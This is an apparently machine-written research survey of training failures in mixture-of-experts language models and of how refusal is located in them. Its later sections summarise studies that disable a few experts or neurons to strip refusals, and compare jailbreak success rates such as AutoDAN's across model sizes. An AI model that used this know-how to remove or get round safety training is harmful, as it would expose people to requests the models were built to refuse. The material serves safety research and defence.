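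Arcee had trained two smaller models, with 6 and 26 billion total parameters, partly to validate the recipe for Trinity Large. Both used fixed steps and trained on 10 trillion tokens without a loss spike. But they activated 8 of 128 experts, a sparsity of 16, while Trinity Large activates 4 of 256, a sparsity of 64. Because the small models tested the recipe at a quarter of that sparsity, their success gave little assurance about the large model's routing.

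The published batch sizes suggest that sparsity did not leave each expert in Trinity Large with too few tokens. The 26-billion-parameter model started with 16.8 million tokens per step, or about 1.05 million per expert. Trinity Large started with 100.7 million, or about 1.57 million per expert. If the failed runs used the same batch size as the final one, experts in the large model received more tokens per step on average. Size, sparsity, precision, expert width and data all changed together between the two models, and all remain possible causes.

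Like Trinity, *Motif 3* (2026) reports occasional routing collapses, even after its developers strengthened the balancing. They repaired each affected layer by copying in the router and biases of a healthy neighbouring layer, and the collapses eventually stopped.

### What Moonshot changed for Kimi K3

K3's routed experts work on a compressed version of each token. The layer reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, sends these to the chosen experts, adds up their outputs and expands the sum back to 7,168. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) credits this design, LatentMoE, to Elango and colleagues. The compression halves the data that travels between processors for each chosen expert. In an August 2026 post, the Moonshot AI researcher Su Jianlin explained that this saving let the company use 16 of 896 experts for each token instead of the 8 of 448 it had planned. Both configurations have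 a sparsity of 56, but the larger one allows far more combinations of experts.

Compression and expansion add steps to the calculation, and each step can magnify an unusually large number. Moonshot added three safeguards and called the result Stable LatentMoE.

**Quantile balancing** replaces the fixed step with a direct calculation, which Su (2026) had derived in *MoE World Tour* by treating load balancing as an optimal assignment problem. For example, if a layer chooses one of four experts for each token in a batch of eight, each expert should receive two tokens. An expert with a bias of zero might receive none, missing the cutoff by 0.02 on one token, 0.05 on another, 0.09 on a third, and more on the rest. At 0.001 per step, it would need about fifty steps to receive two tokens. Quantile balancing sorts the shortfalls and sets the bias to a value between the second and third, such as 0.07,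 which gives the expert two tokens in a single update.

The new bias for expert *e* is the *k*/*E* quantile of τₜ − *s*ₜₑ over all tokens *t* in the batch, where *s*ₜₑ is the expert's score for the token and τₜ is the token's cutoff. In practice the result is approximate, because changing all the biases together moves the cutoffs and the next batch contains different tokens. K3's batch is also spread over many processors, so K3 estimates the quantile from a histogram that combines their counts.

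According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the K3 report proves that this method can in theory balance the loads perfectly. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related proof for a fixed set of scores. Such a proof does not establish how well the biases keep up with scores that change during training.

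Different tokens use different sets of experts with different weights, so the sum of the experts' outputs can vary widely in size. K3 normalises this sum to a standard size before expanding it.

**A capped activation.** The usual activation function, SwiGLU, takes one number *g* from each of an expert's two lists and its partner *u* from the other, and outputs *g* σ(*g*) *u*, where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives K3's replacement as

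4 tanh(*g*/4) σ(*g*) × 25 tanh(*u*/25).

SwiGLU and K3's function give almost the same output for small inputs. With *g* and *u* both equal to 1, SwiGLU gives 0.73 and K3's function gives 0.72. With *g* = 20 and *u* = 50, SwiGLU gives 1,000, while K3's function gives about 96 and can never exceed 100. StepFun had already arrived at a cruder limit for the same reason, which makes it more likely that the problem is common to large sparse models and not specific to one company's code.

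### Tests of these remedies at smaller scale

K3 combines all three safeguards in one run, so other groups' experiments better show what each contributes. Alibaba's Qwen team compared balancing methods on models with 18.9 billion total parameters and 768 experts, of which 3, 5 or 10 process each token. *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes both older bias methods in control-engineering terms. A fixed-step bias accumulates past errors but ignores their size, while quantile balancing responds only to the current batch. The paper's own method accumulates errors in proportion to their size and adds a further correction when an imbalance is getting worse.

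The table shows the worst overload in any layer at any point during training on 120 billion tokens. The first number is the busiest expert's load as a multiple of its fair share. Papers usually subtract one from this number and call the result MaxVio. The percentage is the share of all tokens that went to that expert, calculated from the first number.

| Balancing method | 3 of 768 | 5 of 768 | 10 of 768 |
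|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uneven loads | 72 (28%) | 51 (34%) | 17 (23%) |
| Fixed-step bias | 212 (83%) | 117 (76%) | 70 (91%) |
| Quantile balancing | 32 (13%) | 22 (14%) | 11 (14%) |
| ID balancing | 16 (6%) | 11 (7%) | 9 (12%) |

The busiest expert's load rises steeply with sparsity as a multiple of its fair share, but not as a percentage of all tokens. With fixed steps, one expert briefly received most of the tokens at all three sparsity levels. Because the fair share is smaller in a sparser model, the same routing fault does more harm there relative to a balanced layer, even if the expert receives no larger a percentage of the tokens.

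Quantile balancing clearly prevented the worst overloads in these runs, though the team's tables give only one figure per setting and no spread across seeds. It did not make the models better, as the final losses of the three bias methods differed by at most 0.0023. The ranking of the two newer methods depends on the learning rate. When the team held the rate at 2.3 times its usual peak throughout training, the worst overload was 4 times the fair share with quantile balancing and 13 times with ID balancing.

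The same team varied model size while keeping 10 of 768 experts active. As total parameters rose from 18.9 to 69.9 billion, the worst overload under ID balancing hardly changed. Under the penalty method, the published ratio between the two methods implies that it rose from 17 times the fair share to somewhere near the maximum of 77. This is reasonable evidence that size has an effect at constant sparsity, but that effect depends entirely on the balancing method, and the larger models also trained over a longer window.

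Neitemeier and colleagues at Aleph Alpha tested how precisely the quantile has to be calculated. Their models have 7.5 billion total parameters and use 6 of 256 experts for each token. Some implementations calculate a quantile on each processor and average the results. Replacing that average with the exact quantile for the whole batch lowered the busiest expert's load from 1.92 to 1.74 times its fair share over 100 billion tokens. Prediction also improved on all six benchmarks, but they ran each version with only one seed, so this could be partly luck. They did not compare quantile balancing with fixed steps.

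They also measured the load within the small portion of the batch that a group of processors handles at one time, and found that the busiest expert still received more than six times its fair share. One bias per expert cannot fix this, because an expert may be overloaded in one portion and idle in the next. K3 handles the remaining imbalance separately by copying busy experts to other processors when needed, as *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* describes.

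*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* reproduced part of the problem in much smaller models, with 55 and 108 million active parameters, using three seeds for each main comparison. It measures the gap between the highest and lowest bias in a layer, which shows how strongly the biases have to counteract the router. In the first MoE layer of the smaller model, the average gap was 0.084 with AdamW and 0.194 with Muon. Muon made the inputs to this layer's router more alike, so the same experts scored highly for every token. The busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share for hundreds of steps, until the biases adjusted. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003.

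### Size, sparsity or something else

| Failure | Large model | Smaller model that showed it | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway attention scores | Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion | 53 billion | Muon |
| Dead experts with normal loads | 180 billion, Jin, Li and colleagues | 60 billion, with 1 billion active | Early training of the lowest layers, AdamW's ε |
| Activation blow-ups | Step 3.5 Flash, 196 billion | None reported | Activation function, Muon, training length |
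| Rare jumps from rounding | Step 3.5 Flash, 196 billion | None reported | Precision, number of matrices |
| Routing collapse | Trinity Large, 400 billion | None in 6 and 26 billion, at lower sparsity | Unknown |

None of these failures clearly depends on total size alone. The optimizer contributed to at least three of them, and a small model can use the same optimizer as a large one. A small model can also have as many experts as a large one, which is why the 60-billion-parameter model was so informative even though it took little compute to run.

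Training length is harder to reproduce in small experiments. In early runs of Laguna M.1, an open MoE model, experts began to collapse only after about 450 billion tokens, according to the Muon study's survey of other reports. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the highest expert load in the first MoE layer grew from 4.8 times the fair share near the start of training to about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the highest load in the median layer stayed close to 1.2 times. The main runs in the Muon study lasted 1 billion tokens, and those in the table of balancing methods lasted 120 billion, so a method that controlled the loads in those runs may still fail in longer ones.

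### What laboratories leave out

Developers write technical reports about models they release, so they rarely write one about a run that failed permanently. Even reports on successful models tend to present the final run first. The Trinity report's abstract reports zero loss spikes, and the collapsed runs appear in a discussion near the end. AI Council's *Trinity*, the summary of a conference talk about the model, openly mentions both. A model with a smooth published loss curve may have needed several restarts or manual changes during training.

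This makes the reports good evidence that a failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. They are even weaker evidence of which fixes work. A laboratory that has rescued an expensive run has little reason to remove the fixes one at a time to see which ones mattered, so unnecessary fixes can pass from one training recipe to the next. Recipes already differ in how they train the router. According to the Muon study, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 appear to train it with Muon, while those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and MiMo-V2.6 do not, and no model report includes data comparing the two choices.

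Outsiders can check some of this when the weights are public. Jin, Li and colleagues examined several released models and found collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of Kimi K3, the balancing bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens, and it sometimes promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. K3 still performs well, and it is unclear whether it would perform better if the biases had less effect.

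## Experiments inside trained models: where refusal is located

Researchers can also study how a released model behaves by examining its weights. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help stealing someone's identity. In a sparse model, those refusals might depend on a handful of experts. If so, someone able to edit the weights could switch off the refusals, and the developer would know which parts to protect. The refusals might instead depend on hundreds of experts, or on attention. Several groups have investigated this by recording which experts handle harmful requests and then disabling or retraining some of them. Most of these experiments used models with less than a fiftieth of Kimi K3's parameters.

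### Twelve experts out of 6,144

Most later work responds to a result in *SAFEX* (2025), by Lai, Liao and colleagues. They gave four models three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten to get past the model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and harmless requests. They counted how often each expert was active for each set.

A single count may depend on which prompts are in the set, so the researchers drew repeated random samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top in every sample. For example, if the top three experts were A, B and C in one sample, A, C and D in another, and A, C and E in a third, only A and C would stay on the list.

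Lai and colleagues reasoned that experts on the list for both plain and rewritten requests help to recognise harmful content. They considered experts on the list for plain requests only more likely to produce the refusal, because jailbreaks often prevent it. Qwen3-30B-A3B had 12 of these refusal experts among its 6,144. Disabling them lowered the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 93.6% to 71.6%, a drop of 22 percentage points that the paper reports as 22%. Most of the model's refusals therefore did not need those 12 experts.

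In the other three models, disabling two to five experts lowered refusals by 19.6 to 22.4 points. Lai and colleagues did not compare this with disabling the same number of randomly chosen experts. Their closest comparison to a control used a version of the selection without repeated sampling, which picked 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling those lowered refusals by only 7 points.

General damage to the model could also explain part of the drop in refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, applied the same kind of masking to five models, and the models' average score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. Fewer than half of the resulting harmful answers were coherent.

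### Does routing depend on the topic or on the refusal?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the router picks experts mainly by topic, and that the same experts produce either a refusal or an answer. A competing explanation for the *SAFEX* result is that the router sends harmful requests to a special group of experts that refuse them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models. Each model processed a harmful request followed by a refusal, then the same request followed by a compliant answer. For each layer, they compared the eight most-used experts between the two responses. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests. The table shows how many of the eight experts matched, averaged over layers.

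| Model | Same request, refusal and compliance | Different requests, both refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the request affected which experts a model used more than changing the answer did, though only slightly more in the Qwen model. In another test, an added instruction made the model refuse harmless tasks. At least seven of the eight experts were the same whether the model did or refused a coding or translation task. Only 2.93 of the eight matched on average between refused coding tasks and refused translation tasks.

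The last test compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Routing differed by 0.10, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs of requests. This is the weakest of the tests because it used only seven pairs, and some of them differ in more than intent. For example, a request about breaking up a marriage is paired with one about courtship. The 0.10 difference is also more than 40% of the difference between random pairs, so intent may still have a noticeable effect on routing.

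The overlap figures are averages over many experts, so they can hide a small group that differs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 7.18 out of 8 experts match in each layer, so 0.82 differ, or about 39 across the model's 48 layers. The 12 refusal experts from *SAFEX* could easily be among them. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-20B gives only about two differing experts in total, so a routing switch is much less plausible there.

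### Often used, but not always important

*SAFEX* identified experts by how often they were active. In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) tested whether frequency is a good guide to an expert's importance. They ranked the experts in five models by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They also ranked them by sensitivity, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on the router weights that select an expert. They then disabled the same number of experts from each ranking and at random, and gave each model 100 new harmful prompts.

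Disabling experts chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than disabling those chosen by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons. When both sets came from the same layers in the same proportions, the experts chosen by sensitivity had the larger effect in 23 comparisons and an equal effect in two. The largest effect was in OLMoE, where disabling 21 experts chosen by sensitivity cut refusals from 34 to 9. Disabling 21 experts chosen by frequency or at random made OLMoE refuse more often, so a researcher who looked only at frequency might have concluded that it had no safety-critical experts.

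For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results look very different from those in *SAFEX*. Disabling the ten experts ranked highest by frequency lowered refusals from 94 to 90. Even when experts were ranked by sensitivity, it took disabling 57 of them to lower refusals to 74, a relative drop of 21%. The two groups used different prompts. Lai and colleagues also counted the experts active while the model wrote its answer, whereas Siddiky and colleagues counted only those active while it processed the prompt. The number 12 therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

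Siddiky and colleagues labelled every response by hand and found no garbled ones, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for their results. But they calculated sensitivity from how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, which has no direct connection with refusal. It is unclear why this measure picks out the right experts.

### Refusal outside the experts

Some of the refusal signal does not come from the experts. Research on dense models had found that a model's internal state differs in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless requests, and that refusals depend on this direction. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE to measure how much of this direction's effect they could reproduce with the output of one expert.

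A single expert chosen from anywhere in the model reproduced 78% of the effect on average. The figure fell to 54% when the expert had to come from the layer where the full signal worked best. The rest of a layer's signal comes from attention and from earlier layers.

The share also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Adding safety guidelines to the system prompt reduced the best single expert's share at the fixed layer from 69% to 16% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 49% to 1% in Mixtral, but hardly changed it in OLMoE. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusals learned in training, while attention handles those that the system prompt calls for. They have not yet tested attention separately.

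They also tested whether the experts that harmful prompts activated unusually often or rarely were better choices than random ones. This was true only in GPT-OSS-20B. Even there, the router spread its weight almost evenly over the four experts it chose for each token, so it makes little sense to treat the one with the most weight as dominant.

### How these findings could all be true

An expert could receive most tokens about chemistry, whatever the user's intent, and add a signal that leads to a refusal when a request is dangerous. Disabling this expert would reduce refusals, as in *SAFEX*. Dangerous and harmless chemistry questions would be routed almost identically, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. How often the expert is active would reveal little about its role in refusals, as Siddiky and colleagues found, because it processes chemistry tokens in both cases.

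Most of the evidence can be reconciled if the router selects experts mainly by topic, some of those experts contribute much more to refusals than others, and attention also contributes. Disabling an expert can show that refusals depend on it, but not that the router selected it because the request was harmful.

The router may still matter more in some models, depending on their training. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse models to refuse harmful requests, updating all their parameters. When they then restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. The training had largely changed the router to bypass certain experts, which remained unsafe.

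Refusal could therefore be located in different places in two models of the same size because their safety training differed. That makes it hard to attribute any difference between a small and a large model to size. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which differ mainly in post-training, would make a useful comparison.

### Shared experts

These studies repeatedly use Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE and Mixtral, none of which has a shared expert. K3 has shared experts, and a refusal signal stored in them would not depend on the router.

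In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) examined four models that do have shared experts. They looked for safety neurons, individual units inside an expert that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The density of these neurons in shared experts was 63% to 89% of that in routed experts. They then disabled safety neurons in one group of experts at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

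| Model | Total parameters | Unchanged | Shared experts affected | Routed experts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 27.5 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 16.4 billion | 61.3 | 60.3 | 74.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 20.7 | 14.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Changing the shared experts made only Qwen1.5-MoE comply more often, by 5 points. The routed experts mattered more in three of the four models. Meng and colleagues believe that refusal in Qwen3.5 is located mostly in the routed experts, but disabling neurons there also made almost no difference on plain harmful requests. Other parts of the model may be able to produce refusals without those neurons.

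The role of shared experts shows no clear trend with total model size, and the experts differ greatly in width. The shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE is 5,632 units wide, eleven times as wide as the one in the larger Qwen3.5 model. The width of K3's shared experts is probably a better predictor of their role than the model's total parameter count.

### Would it be twelve experts in K3, or 160?

K3 has 896 routed experts in each of its 92 MoE layers, or 82,432 in total. If a 22-point drop in refusals depends on a fixed number of experts, it would take 12 in K3, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If it depends on a fixed share of experts, it would take about 160, since 12 is 0.195% of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If it depends on a fixed number of parameters, it would take about two, since an expert has about 33 million parameters in K3 and fewer than 5 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

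Results from Qwen3-30B-A3B alone cannot show which of these rules applies, if any. But *SAFEX* also covers three other models, and the drop in refusals was similar in all four.

| Model | Routed experts | Disabled | Share disabled | Drop in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 0.78% | 19.6 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 0.35% | 22.4 points |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% | 20.8 points |
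| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 0.20% | 22.0 points |

From the first row to the last, the total number of experts grows 24-fold and the number disabled grows sixfold, so neither the number disabled nor its share of the total is constant. A power law through those two rows has an exponent of 0.56. It gives between 5 and 6 disabled experts for the two models in the middle, close to the actual 5, and about 50 for K3.

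The fit is neat but probably means little, because it rests on only four models from three companies with different training recipes. The selection rule also determined how many experts to disable, and nobody checked whether disabling fewer would have had the same effect.

Evidence from one model family seems to favour the view that a fixed share of experts holds the refusals, whatever the model's size. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) disabled 20 of 768 experts in GPT-OSS-20B (2.6%) and 100 of 4,608 in GPT-OSS-120B (2.2%) to make the models less safe. But they chose these numbers to balance the effect on safety against the effect on general performance, so the numbers don't measure how many experts hold the refusals.

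In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Fayyaz and colleagues disabled 480 experts, Siddiky and colleagues up to 57, and Lai and colleagues 12. The largest number is 40 times the smallest. Extrapolating from Lai and colleagues' result to K3 gives 12 experts if the count stays fixed and 160, about 13 times as many, if the share stays fixed. The choice of method therefore makes more difference than the choice between a fixed count and a fixed share.

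The studies define safety-critical experts differently. In *SAFEX*, the refusal experts are more active on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for nearly the opposite group, the experts that become more active when a jailbreak succeeds.

Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, studied the largest model in this research, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They disabled 10 of its 14,848 routed experts, or 0.07%, the smallest share in this research. On a set of 1,360 prompts about politically sensitive topics, R1 then answered 52% of those it had previously refused. Its scores on a general conversation test did not fall.

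Dahlke and colleagues included a random control. On their first set of questions, disabling the ten chosen experts removed about 40% of refusals, while disabling ten random ones removed about 9%. So a small number of experts can matter in a very large model. But R1 gave these refusals as a stock sentence, without its usual reasoning, and they mostly concerned politics in China. Such uniform behaviour may be easier to locate than refusals of harmful requests in general. Dahlke and colleagues also decided in advance to disable only about ten experts, to limit side effects, so the low share of experts disabled doesn't show that a fixed count is the right rule.

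K3's design could plausibly lead to either result. It has many narrow experts, so a behaviour could fit into a smaller part of the model, which would make it easier to remove. But in some layers the balancing bias often overrides the router's first choice, and experts used in place of one another may learn similar behaviour, including refusal.

Several groups, including Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues in *GateBreaker*, have greatly weakened refusals in open sparse models by changing a very small part of them, so the risk is real even though the numbers are uncertain.

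### The sizes of the models tested

| Study | Models | Total parameters | How many times larger K3 is than the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFEX* | 4 | 14 to 47 billion | 60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, routing tests | 3 | 16 to 31 billion | 92 |
| Siddiky and colleagues | 5 | 7 to 47 billion | 60 |
| Marbut and colleagues | 3 | 7 to 47 billion | 60 |
| Liang and colleagues | 3 | 7 to 47 billion | 60 |
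| Meng and colleagues | 4 | 14 to 35 billion | 80 |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | 6 | 7 to about 120 billion | 23 |
| Dahlke and colleagues | 1 | 671 billion | 4 |

The same few models appear in several rows of the table, so the coverage is narrower than it looks. For refusals of harmful requests, the only model above 47 billion parameters is GPT-OSS-120B. Marbut and colleagues expect their results to hold in full-size models, because similar methods have worked across dense models, but they lacked the computing power to check.

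The model with the most parameters also doesn't always have the most experts. Mixtral is the largest model in four of these studies but has only 256 routed experts, while the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. If the number of experts matters more than the number of parameters, R1 is the closest to K3, though K3 still has more than five times as many experts.

### Safety training designed for sparse models

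Ordinary safety training may succeed by changing only the routing, which a developer can prevent by training the experts directly. Liang and colleagues alternate between two steps. In the first, they freeze the router and teach refusal to the experts that become more active in successful jailbreaks. In the second, they freeze the experts and train the router to route a rewritten harmful request like the plain version.

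They report near-perfect resistance to single-message jailbreaks in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, with little loss of general ability. The router step also limits unnecessary refusals. In one test on OLMoE, leaving it out raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 12 percentage points.

Protecting only the routing is less effective. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called SafeMoE, which keeps a model's routing close to its original pattern during later training. SafeMoE reduced the average success rate of their own attack on three models from 61% to 46%. Its effect was limited because the attack changed the experts, not the router.

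SEAL instead strengthens refusals in the shared experts. Meng and colleagues trained small additions to these experts on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, changing at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell in all four models:

- from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE-16B
- from 27.5% to 15.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE
- from 20.7% to 2.4% in GLM-4.7-Flash
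- from 5.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Average scores on five general tests fell by less than one point. Jailbreaks still worked 24% to 58% of the time, and retraining on 300 harmful examples raised compliance back to between 47% and 87%.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, training the shared experts with a variant of SEAL reduced compliance to 13.1%. Training ten highly ranked routed experts reduced it only to 18.8%, even though they had four to five times as many trainable parameters. Training the shared experts and three routed experts together reduced it to 8.2%.

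The Qwen3.5 results show that SEAL can't be assumed to work on every model. When Meng and colleagues disabled safety neurons in Qwen3.5's routed experts, the original model complied with 5.9% of harmful requests and the SEAL version with 13.2%, even though SEAL had made the model safer in normal use. They suspect that the model's narrow shared expert could not make up for the disabled neurons, and that training the shared expert disturbed the routing. They tested models only up to 35 billion parameters and leave larger ones as an open question.

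## Comparisons across sizes: jailbreaks, adversarial training and data poisoning

Researchers can also attack models of many sizes without examining their internals and compare how often the attacks work. These comparisons can show a trend across sizes, which experiments on the internals of a few models cannot. But most of the evidence on size and vulnerability comes from dense models, because developers have released many dense families in a wide range of sizes and few sparse ones.

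### Robustness without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied two families of dense models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as spotting spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. Each classifier gives one of two answers, so it is clear whether an attack has worked. The team counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes afterwards reflect poor robustness rather than poor ability.

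The attacks added text to the input to change the model's answer. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5, size gave some protection on two of the four tasks.

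Larger models were consistently more robust in only one test, which measured how often attacks overcame the refusals of the chat versions of Qwen2.5. These versions had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe that larger models benefit more from it.

### Adversarial training and the cost of an attack

To test that explanation, they used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks to its training data and repeats the process. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each round takes more in a larger model. For example, a model ten times as large that needs half as many rounds uses five times the computation.

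Larger models were also more robust when the added text appeared in a slightly different place than in training. No model was reliably robust when the text moved to the start of the prompt.

The team then measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the developer uses more computation for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their computation whenever the developer doubles theirs. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, which favours the attacker because the attack succeeds more often when both sides increase their computation by the same factor. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much.

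The balance between attack and defence compute also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, on classification tasks, with one type of defence. The two uses of compute also differ, since the developer trains the model once but the attacker in this study had to search for a new attack on each input.

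None of these models was sparse, and it isn't obvious whether sparsity would help attackers or defenders. Both the attack and adversarial training run the model many times, and the compute for each run depends mainly on active parameters. Attacking Kimi K3 therefore takes about as much compute per token as attacking a dense model with 104 billion parameters, but adversarial training also takes less compute than it would for a dense model with the same total parameters. It is unknown whether a sparse model can learn from as few attacked examples as a dense model with the same total parameters, or needs as many as one with the same active parameters.

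### Larger models can understand more jailbreaks

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, none of them MoE. It used 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, including asking directly. Across all methods, the rank correlation between model size and attack success was 0.11, which is not statistically significant. For AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two methods that wrap the request in an elaborate text, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable to these attacks.

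They also tested two larger dense models. One belongs to the StableLM 2 family, where the effect of size depends on the attack:

| Attack | Success against the 1.6-billion model | Success against the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 76% | 19% |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 86% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 methods | 68% | 51% |

The larger model refuses plain harmful requests far more often, but it is easier to trick with a complex one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to follow instructions and reason. Some of the smallest models resisted complex attacks because they lost track of the request and wrote something irrelevant.

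A simple model shows how ability and safety training pull in opposite directions. Suppose an elaborate jailbreak works only if the model understands the request and also fails to refuse it. The numbers below are invented:

- **Small model:** it understands 30% of the requests and fails to refuse 90% of those, so the attack works 27% of the time.
- **Medium model:** it understands 80% and fails to refuse 60%, which gives 48%.
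- **Large model:** it understands 95% and fails to refuse 20%, which gives 19%.

Plain requests are easy to understand, so their success rate falls from about 90% to 20% as models get larger. The elaborate attack works best on the medium model. A researcher who tested it only on the small and medium models would conclude that size makes models less safe, while one who tested only the medium and large models would conclude the opposite.

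Published results differ on how vulnerability to jailbreaks changes with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable members of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were dense models of 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively, and both smaller and larger models resisted better. In *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025), the larger members of four dense families, including Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters, were more vulnerable than the smaller ones to an attack that depends on the model's own reasoning. With OpenAI's models included, the average increase in vulnerability was 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the test set.

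Small studies can't settle whether larger models are easier or harder to jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven dense models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. They conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness. But with only seven models, even a correlation of −0.75 would not be significant, so their result is compatible with either a strong effect of size or no effect.

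They also show how much the measured attack success rate depends on the judge. One automatic judge gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, attack success rates of 17% and 41%. The gap was an error, partly because the judge failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes. A second judge put the rates at 17% and 18%. An error like this could create a false trend across model sizes if larger models phrase their refusals differently from smaller ones.

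Models with the same jailbreak success rate can differ in how harmful their answers are. Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker small models repeated generic phrases even when the judge counted the jailbreak as successful, while the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models gave more varied and detailed answers.

For sparse models, the balance may depend on which ability an attack requires. As described earlier, extra experts seem to help more with storing knowledge than with reasoning. An attack in a rare language might therefore become more effective as total parameters grow, while an attack that needs careful reasoning might become more effective as active parameters grow. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied total and active parameters separately.

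### Comparisons that include sparse models

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, put sparse and dense models through the same test. It covers twelve models, with 400 plain harmful requests and the same requests inside published jailbreak texts. With the jailbreaks, the attack success rate in the dense Qwen2.5 family fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The dense Llama models showed a similar fall. Of the two open sparse models, Mixtral 8x7B had a rate of 41.0% and DeepSeek-V3 had 12.0%. (The test also included two closed Gemini 2.5 models from Google, whose sizes are not public.)

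Pal suggests that Mixtral's result is unsurprising if one counts only its active parameters. A rough check is to plot the log odds of success against log size for the two larger Qwen2.5 models, draw a line through them, and use it to predict the odds for each sparse model.

| Model | Measured | Predicted from active parameters | Predicted from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41% | 38% | 17% |
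| DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | 20% | 2% |

Active parameters give the better prediction for Mixtral, but DeepSeek-V3 falls between the predictions from its active and total parameter counts. These are the only two sparse models of known size in the test. They were released a year apart by different companies, and Mixtral was the oldest model tested, so differences in safety training could explain the whole discrepancy.

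The trend among dense models may also partly reflect how Pal tested them. Pal ran most of the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through hosted services, which may add their own filters. The automatic judge also agreed less with a human on the models that seemed most vulnerable. Even so, when Pal removed the share of incoherent answers from every model's success rate, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones.

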